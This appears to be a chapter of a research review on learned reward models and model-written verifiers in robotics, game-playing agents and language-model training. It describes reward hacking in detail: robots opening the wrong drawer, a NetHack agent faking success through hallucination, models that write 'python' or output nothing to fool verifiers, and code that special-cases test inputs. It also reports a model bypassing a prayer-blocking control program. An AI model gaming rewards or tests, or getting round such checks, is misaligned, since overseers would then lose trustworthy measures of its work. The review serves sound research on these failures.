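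An object can also be in the right place without being attached or stable. In an example from Lee and colleagues, a Gemini model graded a toy monkey as lying on the towel while the gripper still held it. To match the simulator check for stacking in CRITICHACK, a reward model would have to tell from images that the cube is within 6 mm of its correct position and tilted by no more than 20 degrees. It would also have to tell that the cube touches the block and not the gripper for the last three control steps. Contact is hard to judge from an image, particularly at the low resolutions that many reward models use.

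Other errors come from states that a successful attempt passes through, such as holding the nut. They matter most when the first reported success ends the attempt, as in Robometer's published training recipe, which also gives a penalty for every step until then. On CRITICHACK's drawer task, Robometer's detector ended 89% of wrong-drawer attempts but 73% of successful ones. It also ended the wrong-drawer attempts earlier, at step 236 on average instead of 295, so they received a smaller total penalty.

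The wrong drawer belongs to a fourth group, in which the scene looks like a typical success. Luo and colleagues rescored the same videos with the instruction changed to "open the top drawer". Attempts that had opened the middle drawer still scored higher than those that had opened the top one (0.75 compared with 0.60). When the instruction was "pick up the cup", every set of attempts scored below 0.02. Robometer's score therefore depends on the kind of task but hardly at all on which drawer the instruction names. Huang and colleagues found a similar weakness in older models, whose similarity scores stayed high when a video was reversed or the instruction was negated.

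Policies can exploit rewards from general-purpose models too. In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained policies on rewards from several such models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The policies quickly found behaviours that the models scored highly but that didn't complete the task. The researchers attribute this to incomplete views and unfamiliar scenes. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro now have successors, which may make fewer such errors.

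### How well the remedies work

Adding cameras mainly helps with problems caused by viewpoint. In the 2017 case, the researchers added thick white lines to the picture so that people could judge depth. OpenAI reports that this addressed the problem but gives no figures. A second camera would probably have addressed it too, but would be unlikely to help with the wrong drawer, which was already in plain view.

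Requiring the VLM to report success on five frames in a row removes almost all independent errors. With a 2% error rate per frame, the chance of five errors in any given group of five is about one in 300 million. But a robot can keep holding a nut or hiding a gap, which can cause the same error in every frame. Huang and colleagues instead limited the reward from errors by rewarding each instruction only once, and only above a high threshold. For one of their two VLM rewards, this raised the MiniGrid score from 12.4 to 31.2 but made little difference in *Montezuma's Revenge*. They then reduced the reward for instructions that the VLM reported as fulfilled too often, and added the exploration reward. This combination scored higher than exploration alone in *Montezuma's Revenge* (0.267 compared with 0.174), but lower in Crafter, a survival game (11.0 compared with 19.7).

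Training a reward model on failures can help more, particularly when the failures come from the policies it will have to judge. Luo and colleagues trained a small success classifier, which they call a verifier, on 384 drawer attempts labelled by the simulator. Three quarters of these came from policies they had trained during development, including some that had been optimised against a learned reward. They tested it from a different starting policy, which succeeded in 23.0% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 16.6%:

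| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +8.4 | +3.8 |
| Verifier | +15.8 | −1.2 |
| Robometer multiplied by the verifier | +15.5 | −0.6 |

The verifier worked as well alone as with Robometer, so adding the general reward model had no measurable benefit. However, the verifier covers only one task and needs hundreds of labels. The experiment also doesn't compare failures from trained policies with ordinary failures, so it can't show how much the source of the failures mattered.

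Schroeder and colleagues used artificial failures to train a general model, SOLE-R1. They created the failures by inserting random actions into simulated demonstrations and playing short stretches of real videos backwards. Robots that started from random behaviour learned 24 of 40 new tasks with SOLE-R1's rewards, and fewer than ten with those of any of the other models. SOLE-R1 also writes out its reasoning at each step and had much more training data, so the artificial failures explain only part of its advantage.

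In simulation, an engineer can also change the images that the reward model scores. After each attempt, Luo and colleagues put every object that the instruction didn't name back in its starting position, rendered the frames again and had Robometer score those. A robot that had opened the wrong drawer now appeared to have opened nothing. Training on these scores raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9, about the same as the control reward. In the stacking arrangement where decoy stacks had reached 69%, they fell to zero, and success rose from 19% to 82%. Rendering the frames again without moving anything back didn't fix the problem. Moving the objects back needs no labels, but it wouldn't correct a premature success on the right object, because the named object stays where the robot left it.

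A physical check is the most reliable remedy if one is available. The control reward in the drawer experiments is equivalent to reading a position sensor on the middle drawer once, at the end of the attempt. It produced more successes than Robometer and no clear increase in wrong-drawer failures. Such a sensor would be cheap to install on a real drawer, but many household tasks have no single quantity to measure. A physical check can also fail badly if its threshold is too strict, as happened with the variant that withheld reward when other drawers moved.

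Before committing to any of these, an engineer can test the reward on the initial policy's own attempts. Luo and colleagues label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, then check whether the wrong-object failures score above the attempts they would replace. The test needs between 120 and 512 attempts, which a person can label from video, while one training run takes 5,040. It correctly predicted whether training would amplify wrong-object failures in all nine of their studies, and they made seven of the predictions before training. Its main weakness is that it covers only failures the initial policy already produces. For example, it could not have detected the problem of the gripper moving in front of the camera if that had not happened in any early attempt.

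## Language-model judgments as rewards in open-ended games

Some games describe events in words, so a language model can judge those events without images. In NetHack, the player explores randomly generated dungeon levels, fights monsters and collects items. The game prints a short message, such as "You kill the newt!", on 10% to 20% of screens. Minecraft and Crafter, a simpler two-dimensional version of Minecraft, don't print such messages by default, but a program can describe their events in similar messages.

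In open-ended games, the obvious rewards are often sparse or misleading. Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) found in *Motif* that an agent trained to maximise its NetHack score killed its own pet in 99.4% of games. Killing the pet earns points, and a living pet kills monsters that the agent could have killed for points. Rewards for more specific goals, such as finding a certain character deep in the dungeon, are sparse.

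A common remedy is an intrinsic reward, an extra reward for exploring that doesn't depend on the task. It usually rewards novelty, but many new things are useless. *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (Du, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a television showing random noise, which would always be new. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about games, so it might be able to identify which new things are worth pursuing.

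### How Motif turns messages into a reward

Motif, the method that Klissarov and colleagues developed, works as follows:

1. The researchers trained ten agents on the game score for a billion steps each, recorded 100 games after every 100 million steps, and drew 500,000 pairs of observations from the recordings.
2. Llama 2, an open language model from Meta, compared the two messages in each pair. Its prompt told it to prefer agents that maximise the score, for instance by killing monsters, collecting gold or going downstairs. It first wrote down what it knew about NetHack, then picked a message or neither.
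3. A small neural network learned to give each message a number that fits these choices, using the Bradley-Terry model. "Neither" counted as a 50% preference.
4. A new agent trained on this reward with PPO, either alone or together with the task's own reward.

Before step 4, a program rescales the network's outputs to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If $r(m)$ is the rescaled value of message $m$, the agent receives

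$$r_{\text{int}}(m) = \begin{cases} r(m) / N(m)^3 & \text{if } r(m) \ge \epsilon \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $N(m)$ is how many times the message has appeared in the current game, counting this time. The threshold $\epsilon$ is the median value, so the less preferred half of the messages earns nothing. This removes some noise, but it also discards the judge's strongest dislikes. Kicking the kitten earns zero instead of a penalty.

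Here is how the division works for three messages with invented values:

| Message | $r(m)$ | First time | Second time | Third time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You find a hidden passage. | 1.6 | 1.60 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| You kill the newt! | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| You swap places with your kitten. | −0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A message's total reward can't exceed about 1.2 times its first reward, however often the message appears, because $1 + 1/8 + 1/27 + \dots \approx 1.2$. An agent that kills a thousand newts earns 0.96 in total, less than it earns for finding one hidden passage. The same rule would have fixed the MiniGrid reward that let an agent earn about 10 by repeatedly dropping and picking up a key, since a bonus of 0.2 would then total at most 0.24.

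When Klissarov and colleagues removed the division, agents got stuck in endless loops. Llama 2's judgments favoured interacting with armour and weapons, which makes sense for a human player, but the agents had no actions for using them. A weakness of the division is that it counts messages by their exact wording, so "2 gold pieces" and "4 gold pieces" each earn the full reward the first time they appear.

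### Results on NetHack

Agents trained only on Motif's intrinsic reward scored higher than agents trained on the score itself, and agents trained on both did better still. Several novelty-based rewards gave no significant improvement over the score alone.

One likely reason is that agents trained on the score rushed down the dungeon for quick points and met monsters they were too weak to fight. Those trained on the intrinsic reward killed more monsters, gained more experience and lived longer. They also killed their pets in only 33.4% of games, although this varied widely between runs. Another likely reason is the timing of the intrinsic reward. "The door opens." was among the highest-rated messages, so an agent earned a reward for opening a door before it had found anything behind it.

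The score still influenced the comparison indirectly, because the prompt mentioned it and the messages came from agents trained on it. When the researchers removed the hints about good play from the prompt, the intrinsic reward still worked well, but the hints clearly helped.

Two sparse-reward tasks required the agent to reach the third or fourth dungeon level. Agents trained on the task reward alone never succeeded, while agents trained with Motif made significant progress even without the task reward.

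### Misalignment by composition

In the hardest task, the agent gets a reward of 50 for reaching the Oracle, a character who lives below the fifth level. No earlier method had made meaningful progress on this task without human demonstrations. A control that gave every message the same reward, with no language model involved, also failed. Motif succeeded in about 30% of games when it combined the task reward with the intrinsic reward.

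But when Klissarov and colleagues watched these agents play, they found that they almost never left the first level. The agents had learned the following routine:

1. Survive for thousands of steps until a yellow mold, a particular kind of monster, turns up.
2. Kill it and eat its corpse, which makes the character hallucinate. Monsters now look like random other creatures.
3. Find another monster and stay next to it without attacking, even if it attacks.
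4. Wait until the monster happens to look like the Oracle. The program that checks for success looks only at what appears next to the agent, so it declares the task complete.

The researchers call this misalignment by composition. An agent trained on either reward alone behaved acceptably, but an agent trained on both learned behaviour that neither reward was meant to encourage.

The name understates the task reward's part in the problem. Its success check was faulty from the start, and agents trained on it alone probably did no harm only because they never earned the reward. Agents learned from the intrinsic reward to survive long enough to find the fault. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which retells the case, reports the researchers' similar guess that better exploration exposed the agent to rarer parts of the game. Llama 2's judgments may also have helped agents find the fault more directly,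 since it gave some of its highest ratings to messages offering the agent a corpse to eat.

Once an agent had found the trick, the reward weights strongly favoured it. The researchers multiplied the task reward by 10 and the intrinsic reward by 0.1, so a hallucinated success earned 500 before any further scaling, while a new message earned a few tenths at most.

They then changed the check so that a success while hallucinating didn't count. Agents trained with Motif still found the real Oracle in some games, though less often. So the agents had learned to explore, but the 30% figure greatly overstates how often they completed the task as intended.

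### How the prompt changes the style of play

The hallucination trick also depended on the wording of the prompt. Klissarov and colleagues wrote a second version with nearly the same meaning, in which they replaced "descriptions" with "messages", asked Llama 2 to comment on its uncertainty, and asked which message was most likely to show improvement towards the goal. Agents trained with the resulting reward went down the dungeon and looked for the real Oracle. This change in behaviour would have been hard to predict from reading the two prompts. On the score task, where many styles of play can do well, the rewording made no significant difference.

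Deliberate changes had more predictable effects. The researchers added one of three instructions to a prompt that otherwise gave no advice about how to play:

| Instruction | Measure | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise gold | Gold collected | +106% |
| Go down the dungeon | Levels descended | +17% |
| Engage in combat | Monsters killed | +150% |

The combat instruction had side effects. Compared with the prompt without an instruction, it moved "Really attack the little dog?", the question the game asks before the player attacks a pet dog, far up the ranking. "You miss the newt." and "The jackal bites!" also moved up. The instruction had asked for fighting but not for winning, so Llama 2 favored combat messages whether or not they showed the player succeeding.

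### Labelling messages during training

Motif needs a large collection of messages before training starts. *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (Zheng, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) points out that collecting these messages took an extra billion steps and relied on the game's score, a dense reward that many tasks don't have. The paper's system, ONI, labels messages while the agent trains.

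ONI runs 480 copies of the game, which together take about 30,000 steps per second. A separate computer runs the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, which labels the newest unlabelled messages first, and the agent keeps playing without waiting for the labels. Over two billion steps, the model labels about 810,000 messages, or about one for every 2,500 steps.

Zheng and colleagues compared three ways of turning the judgments into a reward:

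- **Lookup:** the language model labels each message helpful (1) or unhelpful (0), and a table stores the answer. A message without a label earns nothing.
- **Classification:** a small network learns to predict these labels, so it can also reward messages that the language model hasn't labelled.
- **Ranking:** the language model compares pairs of messages, as in Motif.

All three use the same division by the cube of the count. Classification matched Motif on every task except the Oracle, where it did somewhat worse. The researchers knew about the hallucination trick but kept the original Oracle task, so some of the successes on it may come from the trick. The lookup table did nearly as well as classification, probably because the same useful messages recur often early in the game. When the researchers kept only 1% of the labels, the lookup table did much worse, while classification still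 did well.

Ranking brought no clear gain over the simpler labels, and the agent failed to learn when the program removed duplicates before choosing pairs. The researchers suspect that removing them left too few comparisons involving very common messages, such as the blank message, which appears constantly in play but became one of roughly 70,000 entries.

In the original Motif experiments, agents trained on rewards from the largest Llama 2 model did clearly better than those trained on rewards from the smaller ones. But when Zheng and colleagues reran Motif with Llama 3.1, the 8-billion-parameter model did about as well as the 70-billion-parameter one on the two tasks they tested.

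Their most surprising baseline replaced the language-model judge with a measure of similarity between two sums of standard word vectors, one for the message and one for a sentence describing the goal. With the division by counts, this crude reward came close to Motif and ONI on most tasks, but without it the reward never led to success on any of the three tasks in that test. Much of the gain on these tasks may therefore come from rewarding a variety of roughly relevant messages, which doesn't require much understanding.

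Understanding the goal mattered more when it included a prohibition. The researchers gave each method two opposite goals, to collect gold without fighting and to fight without collecting gold. The word-vector reward produced nearly identical agents because both goals mention gold and fighting, while ONI's agents clearly differed. The comparison slightly favours ONI because its prompts also included examples labelled to suit each goal.

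### Rewarding goals that the model suggests

Du and colleagues used the language model earlier in the process, to suggest what the agent should try next. Their method, ELLM, gives OpenAI's language model Codex a description of the agent's surroundings and a list of possible verbs, then asks it what to do. A second model converts each suggested goal and a description of the agent's latest action into vectors. If the similarity between the action and a suggestion is above a threshold, the agent gets that similarity as its reward. The researchers found it essential to reward each goal only once per game.

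In Crafter, agents trained this way unlocked about six achievements per game. Novelty-based methods averaged fewer than three, and an agent rewarded for the correct list of goals reached nine. Du and colleagues had added many senseless actions to the game, such as eating a zombie, so common sense could help more than in the original.

Codex never suggested making a wood pickaxe, so the agent never got a reward for learning this important skill. Codex also suggested some goals that defied common sense, and these made up 16.4% of all suggestions but 32.4% of the goals that earned a reward. Some of this increase is expected, because the agent can't carry out goals that are impossible or don't fit its surroundings, but excluding those would raise the share only to about 20%.

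ELLM also depends on accurate descriptions. In most experiments, these came straight from the simulator. When a trained captioning model supplied them instead, they often included achievements that hadn't happened. Performance dropped but stayed relatively good.

### Reward code for Minecraft

In *Auto MC-Reward*, the Minecraft system mentioned earlier, GPT-4 writes and reviews reward code instead of judging messages. After training, GPT-4 also reads the last 32 steps of ten failed attempts and suggests what to change.

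In one task, the agent had to find diamond ore underground without dying in lava. Three revisions show how each repair can open a new loophole:

1. The first reward paid the agent for moving, so the agent paced back and forth. GPT-4 changed the code to reward visiting new places.
2. The agent kept dying in lava. GPT-4 added a penalty for having lava in view.
3. The agent learned to look straight up or down, which kept the lava out of view but made exploring impossible. GPT-4 restricted the viewing angle, and the agent learned to turn away from the lava and keep searching.

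The agent had already learned the basics by imitating recorded play. These are its success rates on the task:

| Training | Success |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 38.9% |
| With the sparse task reward | 0.5% |
| With GPT-4's code, no review or analysis of failures | 35.1% |
| With review | 40.5% |
| With review and analysis of failures | 45.2% |

With GPT-4's code but no review or feedback, the agent performed worse than with imitation alone. Review could catch mistakes such as checking for "magma" when the game's name for the block is "lava". On the task of obtaining a diamond from scratch, the complete system raised the success rate from 28.8% to 36.5%.

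The system lets GPT-4 choose only the signs of the rewards, to keep them in proportion. Success earns 1, death earns −1, and the shaped part of the reward is 0.1, 0 or −0.1 per step. Reward flooding is still possible, because with the discount factor of 0.99 used here, an agent that collects 0.1 at every step can earn a discounted total of up to 10, ten times the reward for success.

### What a message leaves out

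The judges in Motif and ONI read a message without knowing the state of the game, and so do most of the reward models trained on their answers. An agent can therefore earn reward by producing the right message, whether or not it has achieved anything. Motif's highest-rated messages included "You hear the footsteps of a guard on patrol." and "It's a wall.", which only means that the agent has walked into a wall. Klissarov and colleagues also noticed a general bias towards longer messages.

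In one example, Llama 2 preferred the message "There is a staircase up here." to one about solid stone, on the grounds that a staircase might lead deeper into the dungeon. In NetHack, this message refers to a staircase that leads up, so the answer looks more like a misreading, although the researchers present it as an example of the model thinking ahead.

Dividing the reward by counts limits the damage from mistakes like these. An agent can earn the reward for walking into a wall only about once per game, so it has to produce many different highly rated messages to earn much. In the early levels of NetHack, that usually requires exploring, fighting and finding things. The gains on the sparse tasks are good evidence that this works. But the division does not protect against a faulty task reward, as the Oracle case shows.

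The same message can also be a good or bad sign depending on the game state. *Agent Plasticity* (2026) explains that praying in NetHack heals a character only if it is in serious trouble and hasn't prayed recently. A judge that reads only a message about praying can't tell whether these conditions hold. Going downstairs is ambiguous too. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) points out that progress in NetHack isn't linear, since players may need to backtrack or explore side branches.

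Adding the state could help, but text isn't always useful once the state is available. In MiniGrid experiments, Wang and colleagues removed the written descriptions of events from the reward code's inputs and kept the structured information, such as the agent's position. Performance stayed the same on one task and improved on the other.

In some recent work, language models play the game themselves and receive much more than single messages. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* gives its agents a text description and a map, and uses changes in the game score as the reward. *Agent Plasticity* describes games that Claude Opus 5.5 played with a control program that refused risky prayers. In an early game, the model bypassed the program, prayed at the wrong time and died, scoring 576. In a later one, it waited until the program allowed a prayer, recovered fully and scored 25,822. These are two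 selected games rather than averages, and later agents still sometimes bypassed the check and died.

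## When language models write the rewards and verifiers that train other models

Language models can also supply the rewards that train other language models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a verifier checks each answer and assigns a reward, usually 1 if it accepts the answer and 0 if not. For a maths problem, the verifier may be a program that compares the final answer with an answer key. For a programming task, it runs the model's code on a set of tests. For medical or legal questions, it is often another language model, which checks the answer against a rubric (a list of weighted criteria).

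Training needs thousands of such tasks, so developers have good reason to let a model write them. One model writes the problem and the tests or rubric, and sometimes also judges the answers. Another model, often from the same family, then trains on the result. If both models overlook the same things, the process may never reveal the mistake.

### One forgotten case

Suppose a language model writes the task "Write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers," along with a solution and tests. The solution sorts the list and returns a single middle element, which is wrong for lists of even length, where the median is the average of the two middle numbers. The tests use only lists of three, five and seven numbers. A program with the same error passes every test, but returns 3 instead of 2.5 for the list 1, 2, 3, 4.

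The second model trains on this task with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common algorithm for RLVR that samples several answers to each problem and compares them. If answer $i$ gets reward $r_i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose four of eight programs ignore the even case and still pass the tests. The other four try to handle it, but one confuses odd and even lengths and fails. The seven that pass get an advantage of 0.38 each, and the one that fails gets −2.65. The programs that ignore the even case average 0.38 and the ones that try to handle it average −0.38, so training favours ignoring it.

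The omission can also produce the opposite error. If the writer had included the list 1, 2, 3, 4 and copied the expected output from its own solution, the tests would require the answer 3 and reject every correct program.

One such task would do little harm. But a model that fails to account for awkward inputs in one task may do the same in many others, and the model trained on those tasks can learn to ignore such inputs in general.

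### Random and systematic errors

In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) review 58 studies of verifier errors and their effects on training. They separate random errors, which depend only on whether the answer is correct, from systematic errors, which depend on some feature of the answer.

Random errors are the easier kind to analyse. Let $\rho^+$ be the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts and $\rho^-$ the share of correct answers that it rejects. A correct answer earns $1 - \rho^-$ on average and a wrong one earns $\rho^+$, so the difference is

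$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

If the verifier accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones, $J$ is 0.7. Correct answers still get more reward on average, so the model should still learn to answer correctly, but more slowly. At $J = 0$ the reward carries no information about correctness, and below zero it trains the model toward wrong answers.

Some models can tolerate a lot of random error in their rewards. In an experiment by Lv and colleagues that the review covers, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on a maths test after training with the rewards flipped on 40% of the questions ($J = 0.2$), compared with 75.9% without the flips. But $J$ is only a rough guide, because Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped, where the formula predicts slow learning at worst.

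A model can learn from a systematic error in a reward or verifier. Training can make the feature that triggers the error more common, as with the robot that opened the wrong drawer.

### Delay, plateau or collapse

To compare the two kinds of error directly, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, used a task that a program can grade perfectly, adding and subtracting three to six decimal numbers. They then inserted one kind of error at a time into the grader and trained two models with a variant of GRPO. These are the models' success rates on new problems, graded correctly:

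| Error in the training verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in a common maths format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
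| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Before training, the models solved about 21% and 16% of the problems. Egashira and colleagues describe the effect of random errors as a delay, but OLMo3-7B still finished 13 points lower when the verifier randomly rejected correct answers. The exploitable errors did much more harm. Two words that look equally irrelevant to arithmetic also had very different effects.

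The results differed because the model tended to use each word in a different kind of answer. With "Certainly", the model opened its answer with the word and then usually did the sum correctly. Its performance levelled off because nearly every answer already earned full reward. With "python", the model wrote code it couldn't run and then made up the output. Training rewarded this habit until the model had almost stopped solving problems.

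The researchers measure the difference with what they call conditional advantage. If $S_t$ is the set of answers that contain a trigger $t$, and $A^*$ is the advantage each answer would get from a perfect verifier, then

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{i \in S_t} A^*_i$$

A positive value means that answers with the trigger are better than average. The researchers repeated the experiment with about 60 three-word phrases as triggers. Common phrases tended to cause collapse if their value was negative and a plateau if it was positive. Rare phrases with a negative value did little harm. They became even rarer during training, because the verifier also rewarded correct answers, which were less likely to contain them.

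The verifier's initial error rate predicted these outcomes poorly. In one test, a verifier that accepted near misses on only one side of the correct answer made fewer errors at the start than one that accepted them on both sides. But it trained worse models, probably because it taught them to overestimate or underestimate consistently. In another test, a Qwen model already trained to follow instructions never wrote "python", so the verifier's worst flaw had no effect on it.

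Whether the models exploited the verifier also depended on how reliably it rewarded "python". When it did so only half of the time, the models did not exploit it, likely because a model that solves most problems honestly receives more reward than one that is rewarded for half of its attempts.

Systematic false negatives did less damage because the models could often avoid them. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, Qwen switched to Chinese and kept improving. OLMo instead inserted repeated English words that confused the language detector.

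These were hand-made errors on a single arithmetic task, so the experiment can't show how often real verifiers have flaws this bad. But the overall pattern seems robust, since it also appeared with other random seeds, two other training algorithms and a model with 32 billion parameters.

### Exploits in real verifiers

Gupta and Joshi describe several natural cases. In one, Li, Wu and Liu trained a model on maths problems using a language-model judge that answered yes or no. Five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly because the model learned to return nothing. Empty outputs made up 88% of the judge's false positives. This exploit works on any question and takes no skill to produce. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, 94% of a model's outputs turned into the phrase "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted as an answer.

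The leaky coding tests in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* had a much milder effect. They raised the training reward by 8.4 points, but accuracy on separate tests hardly changed, and false positives didn't become more common over 800 training steps. The gaps in those tests may have differed too much between tasks for the model to find one trick that worked on many of them.

Gupta and Joshi conclude from cases like these that the harm depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the model can find and reproduce the error. Their conclusion fits the controlled experiments well, but the evidence comes from a narrow range of models. Of the 46 reviewed studies that trained a model, 44 used one from Alibaba's Qwen family.

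A rubric can also be wrong even if the verifier applies it perfectly. In a study that the review covers, Mahmoud and colleagues trained models on medical rubrics. With a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the model hadn't met rose from 39% to 65% during training. There was no such trend with a strong judge. But when other judges compared answers without seeing the rubric, they preferred the model from before training on 78% of prompts. The same limit applies to the median task, where the computer runs the tests correctly but the tests are incomplete.

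### When a cheap verifier is good enough

Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) reached a more reassuring conclusion about rubrics in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained Qwen3 models on medical, legal and financial questions, using various language models as verifiers. The verifiers only judged answers against criteria supplied by the benchmarks. Three expensive models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, then graded the trained models' answers to new questions.

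Gemma 4 26B, a small open model from Google, was one of the best verifiers. On average, models trained with it scored one point out of 100 below those trained with the best verifier in each comparison, and got 95% of the available improvement. Grading 1,000 medical tasks cost $0.45 with Gemma and $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6. However, the researchers never trained a model with one of the expensive verifiers, so the study doesn't show how much better that might have been. They also picked out Gemma after seeing the results.

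Agreement with the expensive judges didn't reliably predict which verifier would train the best model. On the hard medical questions, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B agreed with them about equally well (an $F_1$ score of 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement). Training with Gemma as the verifier worked well, but when Qwen3 8B graded a copy of itself, the trained model ended up worse than before training. The researchers don't identify the cause, but an exploitable grading error would explain why verifiers with the same score had such different effects.

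They caution that the three reference judges may share biases with one another and with the training verifier, including biases that matter more as the trained model's answers change. If a style of answer fools both the training verifier and the reference judges, the study would count it as an improvement. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which a model trained with reasoning judges learned to write answers that also fooled a stronger reference judge, and won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark.

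The two sets of results are compatible if the trained models couldn't exploit most of the cheap verifiers' mistakes. Plesner and colleagues didn't test specifically for exploits, and their runs lasted only about 100 steps. In another study in the review, researchers planted biases in a judge, and models took between 68 and 478 steps to exploit the biases they found. Step counts aren't directly comparable between studies, but Plesner and colleagues might have seen worse results with longer runs.

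### How many judges a panel is worth

An obvious response to an unreliable judge is to use several and take a vote. This works well only if the judges make different mistakes. If $n$ judges' errors have an average pairwise correlation of $c$, the effective number of independent judges is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,c}$$

The formula comes from the variance of an average. The average of $n$ independent votes, each with variance $\sigma^2$, has a variance of $\sigma^2/n$. Correlation multiplies this by $1 + (n-1)c$, because errors that the judges share don't cancel out. With nine judges and $c = 0.44$,

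$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.44} = \frac{9}{4.52} \approx 2$$

A hundred judges with the same correlation would count as 2.2, and no number of them could reach 2.3.

Kohli (2026) measured the value of 0.44 in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* by asking nine models from seven developers which of two answers was better. The panel's majority was right 92.7% of the time, and the best single judge 95.5%.

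Kohli also had the models judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges would all be wrong less than once on average. Even when the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9% of the time. Some of these items are ambiguous, so a few of the errors may be reasonable readings. Still, panels of people were about twice as independent on the same material.

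Using judges from different developers barely helped. The most strongly correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each developer, the effective number fell to 1.9. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering slightly increased the correlation.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions and found that they often chose the same wrong answer. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two. More accurate models also had more correlated errors, so better judges may not be more independent. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found signs of shared, confident errors between GPT-4.1 and Claude models on difficult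 science questions, but one of the pairs had only 12 shared errors, so the result could be due to chance.

A related problem is that a single verifier's errors can be correlated when it grades several answers to the same question, as in GRPO. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, measured this on almost 25,000 groups of eight answers to maths problems. The correlation between errors in a group was 0.53, so the eight answers carried about as much information about the verifier's errors as 1.7 independent ones. Averaging over the group thus removes much less error than eight independent checks would. This could happen if the verifier can't read a certain kind of answer. For example, if all eight answers contain a square root that it misreads, it rejects all of them and GRPO gets no training signal from the group.

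The 0.53 may partly reflect question difficulty, since hard questions could produce more errors throughout a group. Xin doesn't separate the two causes. The choice among four rule-based checkers changed whether an answer was above or below its group's average in fewer than 1% of groups, but that comparison wouldn't reveal mistakes the checkers share.

### Audits of coding environments

Programming tasks are a good place to look for exploitable rewards because an auditor can run the code. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) examined 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports with tests. Rajan had language models write changes that passed the tests without fixing the bug, then compared how each change behaved with how the project's own fix behaved.

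For 22.4% of the tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 found a change that passed the tests but behaved differently from the correct fix. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 found one for 57.8%, so an audit's result depends on the attacking model as well as the tests. These rates are also high partly because the attackers saw part of the correct fix, which a model in training wouldn't see. Without it, Sonnet 5.5's rate was 32.0%. Some of the differences may be harmless, because a bug often has more than one valid fix.

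Attacks can show what the tests allow, but they do not show what models learn from them. Rajan also checked 873 solutions that had passed their tests and gone into the training data of an open coding agent. Of these, 19.4% behaved differently from the correct fix on a case that the bug report described. A language model reviewed the differences and judged that 6.9% of the solutions were wrong. Some of these contained a special case for the exact input in the test. No person checked the verdicts, and models from a single family wrote the checks and reviewed the results, so the reviewers could all miss the same errors.

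Model-written repairs were often worse than the original problem. When a model wrote new tests to block the exploits, 61.9% of the tests that gave a clear result rejected the correct fix. A model judge classified the repairs as working for seven of eight exploitable tasks, but running the tests confirmed only one. The first version of the paper relied on the judge and reported that nine of 11 tasks were repaired, a figure that Gupta and Joshi repeat.

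Developers publish little about model-written rewards and verifiers. A brief search found no 2026 training report that gives an error rate for model-written environments. The most informative report it found was *Avalon-M1* (2026), whose developers audited their environments before training and continued during the run by examining the model's attempts. They made 305 fixes across 114 collections of environments. Some environments had exposed the answer to the model, and others had empty problem statements or missing test programs. The report groups problems by mechanism, so it is hard to tell how many came from model-written tests.

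Such errors can affect more than coding skill. *Avalon-M1* cites MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), who found that models that learned to hack rewards in real coding environments also became misaligned in broader ways, such as sabotaging work.

### Which checks add independent information

A second opinion is useful to the extent that it doesn't depend on the first model's judgment. Running the code is only partly independent. On the list 1, 2, 3, 4, it shows that one program returns 3 and another returns 2.5, but not which is the median. Rajan could settle such cases because the projects' own fixes were available. If the task writer had also written the reference solution, comparing a program with it would only show whether the program shared the writer's mistake.

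Execution can also test the grader. Rajan corrupted correct outputs for 40 scientific tasks in known ways and ran the graders on them. Five graders accepted outputs that were clearly wrong. This method needs no language model, and nobody has to guess which exploit a model will find.

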